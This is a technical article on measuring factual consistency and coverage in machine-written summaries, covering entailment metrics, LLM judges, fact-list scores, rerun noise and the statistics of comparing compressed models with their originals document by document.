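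Lookahead decoding produced 13 percentage points more error-free summaries on XSum. Wan and colleagues report that the summaries also became 7% less abstractive, meaning they reused more of the article's wording, but argue that the much larger relative gain in faithfulness makes up for this. However, Dreyer and colleagues made BART's XSum summaries about 8% less abstractive just by rewarding copying, and accuracy rose by 6.4 percentage points. If the two studies' measures are comparable, copying could account for about half of lookahead's gain.

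Dreyer and colleagues also propose a single adjusted score:

(2 × factuality + abstractiveness) ÷ 3

Abstractiveness here is 100 minus a combined measure of overlap with the source. The formula is easy to apply, but it favours new wording. On CNN/Daily Mail it gives 66.7 to ordinary decoding and 74.7 to the strong penalty, even though people found errors in almost a quarter of the sentences written under that penalty. Someone who cares mainly about accuracy should keep the abstractiveness and accuracy scores separate.

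### Why leaving things out costs nothing

An entailment score checks only what a summary says, so a short and cautious summary has an advantage. Suppose each sentence a system writes has a 95% chance of being supported, independently of the others. The chance that the whole summary is supported is then:

| Sentences | Whole summary supported |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 86% |
| 5 | 77% |

A version that writes one sentence instead of three would score 9 points higher on consistency, even if each sentence were just as likely to contain an error. Averaging the sentence scores removes this advantage, but empty phrases or copied sentences can then raise the score. Taking the lowest sentence score stops padding from raising the result but favours short summaries. Neither method would detect the extra omissions that readers found in the pruned Llama-2 summaries.

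The usual reply is to pair the entailment score with a reference-based one such as ROUGE, as Maynez and colleagues recommended. Despite the evidence against ROUGE, it helps here because omissions affect word overlap far more than wrong facts do. A 56-word summary that shares 22 words with a 56-word reference has a ROUGE-1 score of 39. If compression makes the model leave out an 18-word sentence containing seven of those matches, the score falls to 32. If this happens in a tenth of the summaries, the average falls by 0.7 points, about eight times the 0.09 points lost when one summary in twenty has a wrong number.

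A gap of 0.7 could also come from harmless rewording, but precision and recall help distinguish rewording from a change in length. In the shortened summary, recall falls from 39 to 27 while precision stays at 39. Replacing matching words with synonyms lowers both. Padding lowers precision if few of the added words match. It raises recall if some of them match and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Precision, recall and average length are therefore worth reporting alongside F1.

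This check still depends on the reference. If the reference contains unsupported claims, as most XSum references do, a system that stops making such claims will lose recall too. If the omitted sentence covers something that the reference writer also left out, recall won't fall.

### A metric that penalises omission

A recent embedding model, FOF-80M, makes the opposite error. In *Focus On Facts*, Adeola (2026) observed that embeddings often place two texts close together because they share wording, even if their facts differ. FOF-80M was trained on about 83,000 sets of three texts: an original, a rewrite that keeps all the facts, and a near-copy with one fact changed, such as "beryllium" for "magnesium". Training pushes the original closer to the rewrite than to the near-copy.

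The model placed the near-copy closer in 99.6% of the test sets before training and still in 71% afterwards. The rewrites were about five times as long as the originals, which made the task harder than comparing texts of similar length.

FOF-80M learned to detect texts that contain the same facts, whereas a summary should contain only some of the source's facts. The SummEval experts rated one summary of an article about Chelsea and the footballer Yoshinori Muto 5 out of 5 for consistency. Its similarity to the article was 0.91 with the original embedding model but 0.45 with FOF-80M, apparently because the article has many details that the summary leaves out. Across the SummEval summaries, training reduced the correlation between similarity scores and the experts' consistency ratings from 0.21 to 0.02.

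FOF-80M can also miss serious errors. It gave 0.89 to a summary that the experts had rated 2 out of 5. The summary had the right names from an article about Liverpool's football team but made false claims about a player and drugs.

Adeola describes FOF-80M as a rough fingerprint of a text's facts, not a general factuality metric. A better version might be useful for comparing two systems' summaries with each other, since those should contain the same facts and have similar lengths. The current version, though, would usually rate a summary with one wrong fact as closer to the original than an accurate paraphrase.

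## Language models as judges of consistency and coverage

Entailment scores don't measure what a summary leaves out, and FOF-80M penalises even sensible omissions. Researchers can prompt a large language model to check separately for invented and missing content, and they call a model used this way an LLM judge. LLM judges have revealed large differences between systems with nearly equal ROUGE scores, but the main studies compared separate models rather than two versions of the same model.

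### Overall scores and fact lists

In the simpler design, the language model gives each summary a single score. The prompt contains the source, the summary, a definition of the quality to judge and a scale such as 1 to 10. Hong and Zhang used a judge like this to grade summaries generated with a tenth of the cache.

The other design asks many small yes-or-no questions. A language model first breaks a text into short facts, and the judge then works out two shares:

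- recall = facts on the list that the summary conveys ÷ all facts on the list
- precision = summary sentences that the comparison text supports ÷ all summary sentences

F1 combines them as it does in ROUGE, but the units are now facts and sentences instead of words. Suppose a reference summary contains ten facts, and a three-sentence summary correctly conveys eight of them, including that a company cut 300 jobs. With a perfect judge, three possible changes would have these effects:

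| Change to the summary | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "firm" instead of "company" | 3/3 | 8/10 | 0.89 |
| "900" instead of "300" | 2/3 | 7/10 | 0.68 |
| One sentence with three facts left out | 2/2 | 5/10 | 0.67 |

If a compressed model got such a number wrong in 5% of its summaries, its average F1 would fall by about 1 point on a scale of 0 to 100, while its ROUGE-1 would fall by 0.09 points. The error and the omission have almost the same F1, so precision and recall are worth reporting separately.

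### Equal ROUGE scores, unequal fact scores

Yen, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *HELMET*, used fact lists to test how well models summarise very long texts. Their judge, a version of GPT-4o, compared each summary with a human-written reference. It also rated fluency as 0 or 1, and they multiplied F1 by this rating, so an incoherent or repetitive summary scored zero. When the models could read up to 128K tokens (about 131,000), the results on a scale of 0 to 100 were:

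| Model | Novels, ROUGE-L | Novels, fact score | Legal cases, ROUGE-L | Legal cases, fact score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.0 | 32.9 | 23.8 | 53.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.7 | 19.3 | 23.6 | 43.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.3 | 15.3 | 24.7 | 38.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.4 | 3.1 | 22.0 | 15.1 |

On novels, Llama 3.1 8B scores slightly higher than GPT-4o on ROUGE-L, but GPT-4o's fact score is more than twice as high. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, is within a point of GPT-4o on ROUGE-L but has less than a tenth of its fact score.

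The fact score also rose, as one would expect, when the summariser could read more of the novel. GPT-4o scored 13.6 when it could read only the first 8K tokens and 32.9 when it could read 128K, while its ROUGE-L rose only from 15.9 to 17.0. A Mistral model that wrote the same sentence hundreds of times got 12.3 on ROUGE-L and zero from the judge.

Yen and colleagues had no human ranking of the models to compare with these results. They relied on the expectation that larger models summarise long texts better, which is reasonable for models as different as these but doesn't help to rank near-identical ones. The judge and the GPT-4o summariser were also versions of the same model, which could have biased the judge towards GPT-4o's summaries. Such bias can't fully explain the high scores, though, because Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored higher than GPT-4o on both datasets.

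They did check the judge's individual decisions against human ones, using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.91 for precision and 0.76 for recall on novels, and 0.83 and 0.72 on legal cases. These values are high, but they come from only ten summaries per dataset. For recall, people checked five facts in each summary, which makes 50 decisions per dataset. If half of those facts were present, a kappa of 0.76 would mean agreement on 44 of the 50, and the 95% confidence interval for kappa would be roughly 0.6 to 0.9.

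The judge and people disagreed mostly about facts that a summary only partly conveyed. The judge tended to accept summaries that omitted small details, such as the name of a government department, while people were stricter. This leniency matters little when one model misses most of a novel's plot, but it matters more when comparing two versions of the same model, which may differ only in such details.

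The precision score in this test doesn't measure factual consistency, because the judge's input didn't include the source. A true statement that the reference writer left out lowers the score, and an error that the summary shares with the reference raises it. Fact lists are less sensitive than ROUGE to the reference writer's wording, but they still depend on what that writer chose to include.

### Fact lists drawn from the source

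Drawing the list of facts from the source removes the need for a reference summary, but someone must then decide which facts a summary should contain. In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) defined categories of facts for each kind of document. The categories for meetings, for example, included decisions and proposals. GPT-4o extracted facts in those categories, and three models voted on which to keep. Two expert examiners preferred the resulting lists to generic ones in 75% of comparisons.

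People then checked the summaries of eight systems for three qualities. Faithfulness is the share of summary sentences without a factual error, completeness is the share of listed facts that the summary conveys, and conciseness is the share of summary sentences that convey a listed fact. Systems with similar faithfulness could differ greatly in completeness. On English documents, GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 2 27B scored 86% and 87% for faithfulness, so even a perfectly accurate consistency metric would have given them almost equal scores, but they scored 50% and 37% for completeness.

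Min and colleagues also had four language models judge the same summaries. For English, the correlations between the judges' scores and the human ones were:

| Judge | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.55 |

No judge was best at everything. The correlations are fairly good, but, as in the tests of ROUGE, the wide range of quality among the systems probably raised them. The eight systems included an old model, mT5, with a faithfulness of only 12%.

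The human labels for completeness weren't fully independent of language models either. For faithfulness, annotators saw arguments on both sides, but the researchers considered completeness a simpler task and showed only one suggested answer for each fact, from Llama 3.1 70B. Such suggestions can mislead people. In a similar earlier dataset, whose annotators had seen one model's verdict on each sentence, Min and colleagues found that 95% of the wrong labels matched that verdict. Some of the judges' agreement with people on completeness may therefore come from annotators following Llama's suggestions.

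Judges can also be biased when rating their own summaries. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated its own summaries more generously than the other judges did, while Llama 3.1 70B rated its own more harshly. This bias should mostly cancel out in a comparison between two versions of one model, but a judge from a different model family is safer.

### When overall scores saturate

A metric is saturated when it gives nearly all systems the same score near the top of its scale. Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Preserving What Matters*, while looking for cheaper models to use in the software company ServiceNow's products. Their judge, GPT-4.1, gave each summary overall scores for faithfulness, completeness, understandability and hallucination, where a higher hallucination score means less invented content.

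When eight models summarised 445 contracts, their average hallucination scores differed by at most 0.00225 on a scale of 0 to 1. Changing the score of a single summary from 1 to 0 would shift a model's average by the same amount. On three public datasets of scientific papers, government reports and patents, each of five models averaged at least 9.972 out of 10 for hallucination. The average of all four qualities varied more, but never by more than 0.412 points within a dataset.

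Scores that are almost always perfect can't help anyone choose between two systems, even if the models did invent almost nothing. The ServiceNow judge seems to have missed some errors, because Min and colleagues' annotators found errors in 11% to 17% of the sentences written by six large language models. The figure for GPT-4o, which also summarised the contracts, was 14%. The other models and most of the documents differed between the two studies.

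### Fact, question and entity scores

Fahimi and colleagues proposed a replacement that works from the source. GPT-4.1 reads each document once and lists its facts, the questions it answers, and the attributes of the people, products and other entities in it. It labels facts and questions as main points or supporting details. The same lists then serve for every summary of that document, and the judge checks which items each summary preserves. There are three scores:

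- fact preservation = (main facts kept ÷ all main facts) × (1 − supporting facts kept ÷ all supporting facts)
- question preservation = the same formula, with questions answered instead of facts kept
- entity preservation = attributes kept ÷ all attributes

One of their examples is a settings page that controls which apps can use a computer's camera. The list has four main facts, such as that camera access is currently on, and three supporting ones, such as that blocking access doesn't affect the face-recognition login. A summary by one of ServiceNow's own models conveyed two main facts and one supporting fact, so its fact preservation score was

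2/4 × (1 − 1/3) = 0.33

GPT-4o's summary conveyed three main facts and two supporting ones, but scored only 0.25. The formula penalises detail, so adding true information can lower a summary's score. Fahimi and colleagues defend this by arguing that a summary should compress, but they advise against relying on the fact score alone for documents such as clinical trial protocols, where readers need the details. Mislabelling a fact could also distort the score considerably, because keeping a main fact raises it and keeping a supporting one lowers it.

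### Spread and validity

The new scores had a much wider spread. These are the results for the contracts, next to the judge's overall score for completeness:

| Model | Completeness | Fact preservation | Question preservation | Entity preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
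| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.14 |

Scores range over 0.34 for fact preservation, 0.48 for question preservation and 0.32 for entity preservation, compared with 0.18 for completeness. Much of the spread in the first three metrics comes from GPT-4o. Without it, their ranges shrink to 0.11, 0.15 and 0.18, respectively.

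Fact and question preservation rank the models in the same order as the overall completeness score, apart from a tie between two Gemini models, and entity preservation only swaps Claude and GPT-4.1. On the contracts, then, the more elaborate method mostly widened the gaps between models in a ranking that a single question to the judge had already produced. The hallucination score was saturated and needed replacing, but the preservation scores don't replace it because they measure coverage.

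A spread in scores is useful if it is large compared with the random error and if the top-scoring systems really are better. Width alone isn't evidence that a metric is right, because multiplying every score by ten would make the spread ten times as wide without adding any information. Fahimi and colleagues give no confidence intervals and acknowledge that they didn't compare any of their scores with human preferences.

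Results from their second internal dataset, 235 screenshots from bug reports, give some reason to doubt the scores. The human-written summaries scored lower than all eight models on question preservation and lower than all but GPT-4o on fact preservation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest overall completeness score, but the lowest question preservation score of any model. Perhaps Claude and the human writers included too much detail, or perhaps the formula penalises detail that readers want. The dataset has three human references for each screenshot, and the researchers suggest using it to test their scores against human preferences.

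In a separate comparison, ROUGE-L and the judge's overall score ranked different models first in all four tests on financial and government documents. This comparison also lacked human preferences, so there was no way to tell which top-ranked model was better.

### When omissions look like inventions

Overall scores can also fall sharply for the wrong reason. In two of those tests, five models had to summarise related documents together in under 100 words. Their hallucination scores fell from almost 10 to between 3.6 and 7.0, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet dropping from 10.00 to 3.63 on the financial documents.

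In these tests, the judge compared each short summary with two longer summaries joined together, about 450 to 600 words in all, and often treated missing details as unsupported claims. For example, one summary included the correct statement that a permit programme "was amended", but the judge could mark the summary down for leaving out the law and the year given in the longer text. Fahimi and colleagues read 30 of the low-scoring summaries and concluded that invented content wasn't the main cause of the low scores.

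The prompt may have contributed to the confusion, because it defined a perfectly faithful summary as one with no distortions or omissions. The comparison text may have contributed too, since a true detail from the original documents would look invented if the longer summaries had left it out.

Fact-by-fact checking found that the three models from outside companies represented 96% to 99% of facts accurately, averaged over both tests, so their low hallucination scores were badly misleading. ServiceNow's own two models averaged 81% and 73%, which suggests that some of their errors were real. The judge still gave the model with 73% the highest overall score in both tests. That model also broke the 100-word limit most often, which may have raised its score because longer summaries leave out less, though the study didn't isolate this effect.

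The same confusion could affect a comparison of two versions of one model. If compressing the model makes its summaries shorter, a judge that counts omissions as hallucinations will report more hallucination even if the model invents nothing. The prompt should therefore ask about unsupported claims and missing content separately, and the judge should see the full source.

### Repeated runs

Unlike ROUGE, an LLM judge may give the same summary different scores on different runs, because it usually generates its answer by random sampling. Haldar and Hockenmaier had three open models each label every summary in the SummaC benchmark three times, using the same prompt, as consistent or inconsistent. They measured agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.8.

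| Judge | Alpha between runs | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, majority of three | Accuracy, no sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.79 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Accuracy here is balanced accuracy against human labels. If the labels were split evenly between the two kinds, an alpha of 0.79 would mean that two runs disagreed on about one summary in ten, and an alpha of 0.33 would mean that they disagreed on about one in three. The study didn't include the leading commercial models, which may be more reliable.

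This noise is a particular problem when comparing near-identical systems. Suppose two systems write the same summary for 90 of 100 documents, and the judge gives a different verdict on one summary in ten when rerun. The identical summaries add a standard error of about 3 percentage points to the gap between the systems, although the true difference on those documents is zero. Judging each distinct summary once and reusing the result removes this error.

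For the summaries that differ, taking a majority vote of three runs improved accuracy by 1 to 3 points but tripled the cost. Turning off sampling made the verdicts repeatable but lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 points.

### The numbers on the scale

The choice of scale matters as well. A judge should rank summaries the same way on a scale of 1 to 5 as on a scale of 2 to 6, since both have five steps. Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this on the coherence of SummEval summaries. The rank correlations with human ratings were:

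| Judge | 0 to 4 | 1 to 5 | 2 to 6 | 3 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.34 |

The models tended to give particular scores regardless of the summary's quality. On the scale of 2 to 6, for instance, Llama 3.1 8B gave most summaries a 4. This creates ties between systems, as saturation does, but in the middle of the scale.

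Fujinuma reduced the bias by combining the judge with a smaller model from the same family. For each possible score, the method subtracts the smaller model's log probability, multiplied by a weight, from the judge's. If both models tend to give a 4 regardless of the summary, the subtraction cancels much of that tendency. Qwen's average correlation over the four scales rose from 0.39 to 0.44. The experiment covered only models with up to 14 billion parameters, and larger judges may be less sensitive to the scale. Anyone comparing two systems should at least use the same prompt and scale for both.

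### Reliance on training knowledge

A judge can also rely on what it learned in training instead of the source. Ramprasad and Wallace found that GPT-4o-mini was robust to the empty phrases that raised other consistency scores, but they also tested it on facts from Wikipedia and on articles altered to support a false version of each fact. If an altered article says that Marie Curie was born in Vienna, a claim that repeats this is consistent with the source, while the claim that she was born in Warsaw is true but unsupported.

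With the original articles, where the unsupported statement was also false, GPT-4o-mini scored it above the supported one in only 0.2% of cases. With the altered articles, where the unsupported statement was true, this rose to about 3%, and the average gap between the scores of supported and unsupported statements narrowed.

Three per cent is a low error rate, and most news articles don't contradict well-known facts. But some report changes to those facts, such as a new prime minister or a revised death toll, and a judge trained before the change may rate the outdated version higher. The risk is greater if, as Mahapatra and colleagues suspect, a model that has lost most of its cache to compression answers from its training instead of the document. A judge that learned the same outdated facts would probably accept those errors.

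## Comparing two systems document by document

If two systems write the same summary for a document, that document can't show which system is better. Human judgement costs the most and near-identical systems need it the most, so judges should spend their time on the summaries that differ:

1. Run both systems on the same documents and count the identical summaries, ignoring differences in spacing.
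2. Set the identical summaries aside.
3. For each remaining document, show judges the source and both summaries without system names. Shuffle the documents, and decide at random which summary comes first.
4. Ask which summary makes more unsupported claims, which omits more important content and which repeats itself more. Record the answers separately, then ask which summary is better overall.
5. Report the share of documents with different summaries next to the results.

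*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), an analysis of about 177,000 human comparisons of summaries, also leaves out pairs of identical texts. The human comparison in the pruning study is a good model for steps 3 and 4. Chrysostomou and colleagues also had their judges practise on ten other documents first.

The count in step 1 needs a baseline, because a model's output can change even without compression. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) explain in *When LLMs get significantly worse* that computers round numbers as they add them, so the result depends on the order of addition. Different hardware or a different batch of requests can therefore change the text, even under greedy decoding. *Chinese Decision* (2026), which describes models that answer a question in a single step, reports a test of this on 1,200 decisions. Switching the software that ran the largest model changed 0.8% of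 its answers, the same share as rounding its weights to eight bits.

The remedy is to run the original system twice under slightly different conditions and count how many summaries change. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) cites a study by Blagojevich and Sunderland that reports only the changes quantization causes beyond those caused by restarts, batching and software.

### A worked example

Suppose systems A and B summarise 1,000 articles and produce identical summaries for 900 of them. Of the other 100, judges prefer A's summary for 62 and B's for 38.

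If the systems were equally good, each verdict would be like a coin toss, and the probability of 62 or more heads in 100 tosses is 0.0105. B could have led by the same margin, so the two-sided p-value from this exact sign test is twice that, or 0.021. The evidence for A is fairly good but not overwhelming, since a 60 to 40 split would have given a p-value of 0.057. The 95% interval for A's share of the preferences is 52% to 72%.

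The same verdicts look negligible as an average over all the articles:

| Way of reporting the result | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred, changed summaries only | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred, all articles, with ties split equally | 51.2% | 48.8% |
| Average rating, if each preference is worth one point out of five | 0.024 points higher | |

Averaging makes the difference between the systems hard to see, but it doesn't remove the evidence for it. A's net lead of 24 articles is about 2.4 standard errors whether one counts only the 100 changed summaries or all 1,000. Kübler and colleagues prove that this holds in general.

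Researchers lose the evidence if they treat the two sets of ratings as unrelated samples. With Wei and Jia's estimate of 0.655 for the standard deviation of expert ratings, the standard error of the gap would be 0.029, which is larger than the gap.

The separate questions help explain a preference. The judges in this example might have answered as follows:

| Which summary... | A | B | No difference | p-value |
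|---|---|---|---|---|
| makes more unsupported claims? | 9 | 24 | 67 | 0.01 |
| omits more important content? | 15 | 12 | 73 | 0.70 |
| is more repetitive? | 2 | 3 | 95 | 1.00 |

The sign test ignores the "no difference" answers. Here B is less accurate than A, but there is no sign that it omits more. Running three separate tests at the 5% level gives up to a 15% chance of at least one false positive, so the team should choose its main question before seeing any results.

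### The paired bootstrap

A sign test on ROUGE or entailment scores would ignore the size of each difference. The usual alternative is the paired bootstrap, which Koehn (2004), in *Statistical Significance Tests for Machine Translation Evaluation*, described for BLEU. For scores that are averages over documents, it works like this:

1. Score both systems on every document.
2. Draw a new test set of the same size at random from the same documents. After each draw, put the document back, so that some documents appear several times and others not at all.
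3. Calculate the gap between the systems on the new set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a thousand times, sort the gaps, and discard the 25 lowest and the 25 highest. The rest span a 95% interval.

Suppose the two systems' scores are the same on seven of ten documents and differ by +8, +5 and −4 on the other three, for an average difference of 0.9. A draw that includes the +8 document twice, the +5 document once and the −4 document not at all gives a gap of 2.1. A draw that includes the −4 document twice, the +5 document once and the +8 document not at all gives −0.3. If many of the thousand gaps fall below zero, the test set is too small to show which system scores higher.

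Documents with identical summaries should stay in the bootstrap, because another sample might contain more or fewer documents whose summaries differ. Both systems must also be scored on the same resampled documents each time, just as *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) applies each resample to all the training methods it compares.

Koehn checked the method by splitting 30,000 sentences into smaller test sets. The table shows how often the bootstrap correctly identified the better of two translation systems with 95% confidence:

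| Gap on all 30,000 sentences | 100 sentences | 300 | 600 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 BLEU | 7% | 12% | 10% | 30% |
| 2.0 BLEU | 31% | 65% | 96% | 100% |

For the half-point gap, the bootstrap also picked the wrong system in 2% of the 100-sentence sets and 1% of the 300-sentence sets. The paired systems translated from different languages, so most of their sentences must have differed. When two systems are nearly identical, the differences between their scores vary less, so a given gap is easier to detect.

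The choice of documents matters as well as their number. One system's BLEU score ranged from 21 to 37 over blocks of 300 consecutive sentences, but only from 27 to 31 when Koehn drew the 300 sentences from all over the collection. News articles about one event probably resemble each other, as consecutive sentences do, so a test set should cover many events.

A bootstrap interval covers only the uncertainty from the choice of documents, not a metric's bias against one system's style.

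### How many summaries to judge

Card and colleagues recommend finding the sample size by simulation. The researcher assumes a true preference, simulates thousands of studies, runs the planned test on each and counts how often it detects the preference. In their example, where 65% of people prefer system B, a study of 100 people detects the preference more than 80% of the time, but a study of 25 does so only about 30% of the time. With 25 people, at least 18 (72%) must prefer B for a two-sided sign test to give a p-value below 0.05, so any significant result in favour of B overstates the true preference of 65%.

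For the sign test, a formula gives nearly the same answer as a simulation. These are the approximate numbers needed for an 80% chance of detecting a preference:

| True preference for A | Changed summaries | Documents, if 10% change | Documents, if 2% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 780 | 7,800 | 39,000 |
| 60% | 190 | 1,900 | 9,700 |
| 65% | 85 | 850 | 4,200 |
| 70% | 47 | 470 | 2,300 |

Generating summaries takes much less work than judging them, so a team can run both systems on thousands of documents to find enough whose summaries differ. The team could first estimate the share that differ from a pilot run on a few hundred documents.

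### Counting changed answers in compressed models

Compression researchers have taken a similar approach. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared compressed models with their originals on seven question-answering tests. With six quantization methods, accuracy stayed within 2 points of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, which they call flips.

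It is surprising that the gains nearly match the losses, since a random change should do more harm than good. Dutta and colleagues found that models usually prefer their right answers by a wider margin, so compression changes fewer of them. On one four-choice test, a 4-bit version of Llama 2 70B changed 5.0% of the original's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. Suppose the original had answered 600 of 1,000 questions correctly:

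- 30 right answers would become wrong.
- 53 wrong answers would change, and about a third of those, 18, would become right.

Accuracy would fall by only 1.2 points, although 83 answers had changed.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) found the same pattern in 1,707 published comparisons of compressed models with their originals. The median change in accuracy was 2.2 points, but the median share of questions that flipped was 12%. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different questions right.

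Two compressed models can differ on even more individual items while their average scores stay close. Singh quantized one model to four bits with two methods, GPTQ and AWQ, and tested both versions on 1,000 maths problems. Their accuracies were 0.58 points apart, but on 17.7% of the problems one version was right and the other wrong. Both methods use a small sample of text to guide the rounding, and drawing a different sample reversed the order of the two methods in five of eight experiments. A sign test on one pair of compressed summarisers therefore can't show whether the better method would do better again with another sample. To compare methods, a team should compress the model several times with each, using a different sample each time.

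Researchers disagree about how much flips matter. Dutta and colleagues argue that a compressed model should behave like its original, so any change counts against it. Kübler and colleagues reply that flips also occur without compression, and that accuracy is informative if the test is sensitive enough. They apply a one-sided sign test to the questions where the two models differ, which let them attribute accuracy drops as small as 0.3 points to real degradation.

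Failing to find a difference isn't the same as showing that there is none. Singh recommends declaring in advance how large a difference would be acceptable and then checking that the whole 90% interval lies within that margin. None of the 16 published equivalence claims in the study's audit had declared one. If a share c of the outputs flips and the acceptable margin is m, an 80% chance of confirming equivalence takes about

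8.6 × c ÷ m²

documents, assuming the systems really are equal. With 10% of verdicts differing and a margin of 2 percentage points, that is about 2,150 documents. With a margin of 1 point, it is about 8,600. Singh uses 6.2 instead of 8.6, but that gives only about a 60% chance, because the interval has to stay inside the margin on both sides.

### From answers to summaries

As Singh points out, this kind of equivalence test needs a right-or-wrong verdict for each item, so the formula doesn't apply to ROUGE scores. It does apply to yes-or-no verdicts on whether a summary contains an unsupported claim. *KVDiagnosis* (2026), a benchmark for cache compression, reports both the average quality and how often right answers become wrong. The corresponding measure for summaries would be the number of accurate summaries that became inaccurate.

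A changed summary, unlike a flipped answer, may be just as good as the original. The share of summaries that changed shows how many there are to read, but it doesn't measure damage. Dutta and colleagues call even flips only a warning. They found that compressed models gave worse free-form answers in an 80-question dialogue test. GPT-4's average rating of Llama 2 70B fell from 7.4 out of 10 to between 6.8 and 7.2, depending on the compression method, though some compressed versions of smaller models scored higher than the originals. The researchers also preferred the original model's answers when they read them, but their judgement was subjective and the test didn't include summaries.

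Summaries also change more often than single answers, because each involves dozens of choices. Almeida Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, gave original and altered models the same text and counted how often their most probable next token differed. Across 802 altered copies of 19 models, the share of changed choices was close to the total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the tokens' probabilities. If "close" falls from 0.70 to 0.68 while "shut" and "repair" each gain 0.01, the total variation is 0.02. An average of 0.02 over a long text would mean about 2% of choices change.

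If each token has the same independent chance of changing, the effect on greedy summaries of 56 tokens is:

| Token choices that change | Summaries that change |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 11% |
| 1% | 43% |
| 4% | 90% |

The change in the example with 900 identical summaries is therefore very mild. Almeida Felicio's figures suggest that simple rounding to four bits typically changes at least 4% of choices, though the rate may be lower for summaries because the source text constrains them.

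### Planting known errors

Before relying on an automatic score to compare two systems, a team can test whether the score detects errors that the team has introduced itself. The team takes 1,000 of system B's summaries that people or a careful checker have found accurate, and introduces one error into each of 50 of them, such as a wrong number, a swapped name or a missing "not". It then scores the original and altered sets.

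Suppose a checker accepts 95% of accurate summaries and catches 60% of inaccurate ones on a benchmark. At those rates, it should accept about 48 of the 50 summaries before the edits and 20 afterwards, so B's score should fall by about 2.8 percentage points. If the score falls by only 1 point, the benchmark rates don't hold for these summaries, and the checker could miss a real difference as large as the one the edits created. Fifty errors give only a rough estimate of the detection rate, with a 95% interval of about 46% to 72%. Using 200 errors narrows the interval to about 53% to 67%.

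Other edits test for false alarms. Replacing words with synonyms should leave the score almost unchanged. Deleting a sentence should lower a coverage score but not an entailment score. The team should also compare two runs of the original system, which should rarely differ significantly. Kübler and colleagues checked their accuracy test this way, and it flagged degraded models but not provably lossless changes.

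Planted errors are probably easier to find than real ones. A program can swap 300 for 900, but a compressed model may attribute a quotation to the wrong person in an otherwise sensible sentence. Copying the kinds of errors that people have found in the system's own output makes the test more realistic. Adding the errors to B's summaries and comparing B with A also helps, because the errors must then affect the score noticeably despite all the ordinary differences in wording.

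### Costs, disagreement and rewording

If each pair takes five minutes, two judges together need about 17 hours for 100 pairs and 167 hours for 1,000. Setting identical summaries aside saves 150 hours in the worked example.

Judges also make mistakes, which pull the result towards an even split. If A is really better in 70% of the changed pairs but the judges pick the wrong summary 15% of the time, they will prefer A in

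0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.15 = 64%

of pairs. The number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting the preference then rises from 47 to about 98. Deutsch and colleagues expect that better training or clearer instructions for judges would be more practical than collecting enough extra judgements to overcome the noise.

Asking judges specific questions may also help. In the pruning study, judges agreed more about which summary had more unsupported content (kappas of 0.82 and 0.87 for the two models) than about which was closer in meaning to the source (0.53 and 0.59). When several people judge the same pair, their votes aren't independent, so the sign test should use one combined verdict per document.

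The procedure saves little work when most summaries differ, even if only in wording. If 900 of 1,000 summaries change, judges still have to compare those 900 pairs. Forcing them to choose between equally good paraphrases adds noise, so they should be allowed to answer "no difference" to the overall question too. But ties leave fewer verdicts for the test. If 80 of 100 pairs are ties, the remaining 20 must split at least 15 to 5 to give a p-value below 0.05.

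A program can find the pairs that differ in a number, a name, a negation or the number of sentences. Suppose it finds 150 such pairs among the 900. Judges can read all of those and a random 150 of the other 750, with each verdict from the random sample counting five times. They need to read that sample because the program would miss a change from "may close" to "will close". Testing the weighted total requires a bootstrap instead of a sign test, since the verdicts no longer count equally.
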